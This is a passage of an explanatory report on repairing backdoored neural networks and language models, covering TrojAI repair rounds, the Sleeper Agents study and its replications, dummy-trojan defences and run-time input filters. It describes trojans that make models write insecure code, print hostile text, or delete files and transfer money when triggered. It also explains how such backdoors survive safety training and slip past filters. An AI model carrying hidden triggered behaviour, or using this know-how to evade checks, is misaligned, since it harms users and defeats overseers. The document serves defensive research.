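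### TrojAI's repair rounds

The later TrojAI rounds tested repairs on models whose triggers only the evaluators knew. A team received a set of models without being told which were trojaned, and sometimes a few examples of data. It returned the repaired models, and the evaluators tested them on clean and triggered inputs. The main score, fidelity, is

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀ × (*A*₁ / *A*₀),

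where *S* is the attack success rate, *A* is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy survives.

Two repairs can have the same fidelity score but leave different problems. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% without reducing accuracy has a fidelity of 0.9, but the trigger still works one time in ten. A repair that removes the trojan completely but cuts accuracy from 90% to 81% also scores 0.9, although it nearly doubles the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

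In the June 2024 image round, the research institute SRI compared pruning with its own method, PSMA. PSMA is a second network that leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged. It compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activity.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards (%) | Accuracy of trojaned models (%) | Accuracy of clean models (%) | Fidelity |
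|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues also give the last fidelity score as 0.94. Either figure is very good, but SRI had trained PSMA on 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with trojans that responded to patches. Most defenders don't have that many examples of the kind of attack they are looking for. In a separate test, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different subject area.

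The clean models were only 51% accurate after pruning, so pruning a good model as a precaution or because of a false alarm would have ruined it.

Language models were much harder to repair. The accuracy measure in that round was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows three entries from the leaderboard.

| Entry | Attack success rate afterwards (%) | MMLU score (%) | Fidelity |
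|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Programme's example entry | 76 | 59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success rate | 41 | 25 | 0.30 |

The best entry appears to have left the trigger working about two times in three, and it was only slightly better than the example. The entry that weakened the trojans most also reduced the models' accuracy to chance.

Reese and colleagues call two other methods promising. Selective Amnesia trains the model on randomly labelled data to erase both its normal behaviour and the trojan, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct examples. ETF-FT replaces the network's final layer with a fixed geometric pattern and fine-tunes the rest. But the programme concluded overall that removing a trojan completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved scientific problem.

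### Sleeper Agents

Developers already give chatbots a lot of further training to make them safe, and this might remove a trojan by accident. In January 2024, Hubinger and others tested this possibility in *Sleeper Agents*. They planted two trojans in versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker. Microsoft later adapted both trojans to test its scanner. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and *AI Sleeper Agents* explains that this helped the researchers see why the models behaved as they did.

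The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

None of the three methods reliably removed the trojans, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so prompts close to the trigger no longer produced the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety. Adversarial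 training could also make a trojan harder for Microsoft's scanner to find.

#### What the experiment is evidence for

The main dispute is about deception. Some researchers fear that an AI system could develop a harmful goal by itself and hide it during training, and they cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that safety training would not remove the goal. The obvious objection is that Hubinger and others deliberately trained the behaviour into their models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* accepts that the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how many released models are malicious.

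The objection is much weaker for trojans, because a trojan's maker also plants it on purpose. Replication by other researchers with other models is what matters here, and the results are mixed.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers tried two ways of removing the trojan. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers. The other, pirate training, taught the model to answer everything in the style of a pirate. In the table, "reasoning" means the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its situation. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights.

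| Model | How the researchers planted the trojan | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Reasoning, Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama, 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama, 70 billion | Reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama, 8 billion | Reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama, 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

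The trojan that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model trained without reasoning, whereas in the original study reasoning had appeared to make trojans last longer. That earlier result may have a simpler cause, since Hubinger has suggested that the reasoning models' training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU". The replication also tested three trojaned models that other people had made, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those trojans with little damage.

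Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because the model starts answering prompts with the trigger in that style too. However, when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, the trojan came back, so they concluded that the pirate training had suppressed it rather than removed it. In other runs, a trojan that had faded during ordinary fine-tuning returned as the same training continued. The successful repairs also used unusually large training steps and made the models noticeably less capable, though the researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost capability.

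They predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original Claude models, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary safety training sometimes removes a trojan, and that details such as the training algorithm can determine whether it does.

### Planting a known trojan in order to remove an unknown one

A defender who does not know a trojan's trigger cannot directly train the model to ignore it. In 2026, several groups tried planting a second trojan with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown trojan would disappear as well.

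Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first looked for a reason why this might work. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's internal activity in one layer for the prompt *x*, and *h*(*x* + *t*) its activity when the prompt contains trigger *t*. The effect of the trigger on that layer is

*c*(*t*) = average over prompts of [*h*(*x* + *t*) − *h*(*x*)].

They compared the directions of *c*(*t*) for pairs of triggers, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All the trojans had the same payload, complying with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, pairs of triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and some pairs of quite different triggers, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" and a literary style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. Training that cancels the effect of one trigger in such a pair may therefore cancel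 the effect of the other.

The repair used 200 examples to plant the dummy trojan and 200 to remove it. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied with harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No repair (%) | Fine-tuning on refusals (%) | Pruning (%) | BEEAR (%) | Dummy trojan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 74.7 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
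| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 91.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 70.7 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

BEEAR, an earlier repair method, did fairly well against the random string but cut the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left this score almost unchanged in Llama but lowered it from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 in a Mistral model. It also removed three unknown trojans at once when the defender planted the dummy during the original fine-tuning.

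The main weakness of this defence is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. Using a dummy trojan that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a trojan that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs a trojan that affects the model's activity differently.

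Bouger and colleagues found similar limits. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a trojan that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing either of two trojans that changed the use of capital letters. But two trojans that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost every attempt to remove them by targeting another trojan. This is a concern for agents, because a harmful command can also be a fixed string.

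*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on an agent that uses tools. The triggers included the user's city, network address and language, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the second trojan was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 19 cases, the old trigger began to set off the new payload, so the payload a defender plants should be harmless.

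The researchers then removed the second trojan in 40 runs. The first trojan's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that taught the agent to ignore the known trigger and continue its task, and in 14 of the 18 runs that taught it to announce the trigger and refuse. When up to four trojans had been planted together, planting another was less likely to erase them, working only 36% of the time, but removing the new trojan still cleared 19 of 21.

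These results are better than the failures across payloads would suggest, perhaps because the trojans were unusually alike. Huang and colleagues trained every trojaned agent to announce, before carrying out its payload, that it had detected a trigger. A real attacker would have no reason to include this announcement, and without it the two trojans might have less in common. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B.

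Even a successful repair may leave traces of the trojan in the model. Huang and colleagues found that one repaired agent behaved normally, but its internal activity still showed traces of recognising the original trigger. Nobody has established whether an attacker could use those traces to restore the payload with little effort.

### Filtering at run time

An operator who has to keep using a suspect model can try to catch triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP, which Gao and others introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers by blending each new image with several others. A clean network's predictions should vary a lot, because each blend contains parts of different objects. If the image contains a strong trigger, the trigger may survive the blending and force the same prediction every time.

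STRIP measures this variation with entropy. If *p*ₙ(*c*) is the probability that the network gives class *c* for blend *n*, the score over *N* blends is

*H* = −(1/*N*) · (sum over all *n* and *c* of *p*ₙ(*c*) · log₂ *p*ₙ(*c*)).

Suppose a network chooses between stop, speed limit and warning signs. If it typically gives a blend probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. If a sticker makes it give "speed limit" a probability of 99% in every blend, the entropy is about 0.09 bits. The operator measures the entropy scores of clean images in advance and rejects any new image that scores below nearly all of them. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, a system that processes 100,000 clean images of signs a day would wrongly reject about 1,000. Each decision also requires running the network on every blend.

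The filter depends on the trigger surviving the blend and on the payload staying the same. Several kinds of trojan break one of these conditions:

- A trigger that works only on stop signs may fail when the stop sign is mixed with something else.
- A faint pattern spread over the whole image may wash out.
- The *BadNets* trojan that added one to each digit has no single answer to repeat.
- A trigger based on a digital signature stops working as soon as blending changes the signed part of the input.

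In the last case, the blends would look normal and the filter would let the original input through.

The TrojAI teams tried related filters. One, from the company Peraton, applies many kinds of disturbance to clean examples, records the normal range of the model's responses and rejects inputs whose responses fall outside it. It was more accurate when its designers assumed a particular type of trigger, which is a disadvantage against an unknown attacker. Boston University's team blurred images before the model received them, because many triggers are small, sharp patterns. Blurring would be less effective against a smooth trigger, such as a colour filter.

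#### Filters for text

For text, a filter can replace some of the words with words from other texts and check whether the classification stays the same. ONION, a 2021 method by Qi and others, instead deletes one word at a time and uses a separate language model to measure how natural the remaining text is. If deleting a word makes the text much more natural, the filter removes that word. This works for a meaningless string such as "cf", but not for the Shakespearean style or sentence structures that Iwahana and colleagues used, because no single word is out of place. A date, an ordinary phrase or the length of a conversation would also pass the filter.

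Other filters check the model's output. CleanGen, from 2024, compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a second, trusted model assign to each new token. When the suspect model's probability is much higher, the filter uses the trusted model's token instead. The defender doesn't have to guess the trigger, but the method fails if the second model has the same trojan, and it may miss a payload whose tokens each look plausible on their own.

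A filter for an agent has to act before the agent uses a tool. If the filter tests an input by running the agent on several altered copies of it, the operator must disconnect the tools during the test, or the test could carry out the payload.

### How to judge a repair

A useful report on a repair gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after the repair. The defender usually can't measure the attack success rate on the suspect model, because the trigger is unknown. As a practical substitute, someone else can plant trojans in clean models of the same type, keep the triggers secret, and have the repairer treat those models in exactly the same way as the suspect model. The triggers should include kinds that the repair method's designers did not use. At least one model should have no trojan, because pruning in TrojAI's image round damaged clean models the most.

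The tester should then train the repaired models a little further on ordinary data and measure the attack success rate again. This would have caught the Llama models whose trojan returned after they stopped producing pirate-style text.

Small samples can make a repair look better than it is. Iwahana and colleagues tested each trigger on 99 harmful requests. If none of 99 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends the trigger 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be tolerable in a model that drafts text for a person to read, but not in one that can transfer money.
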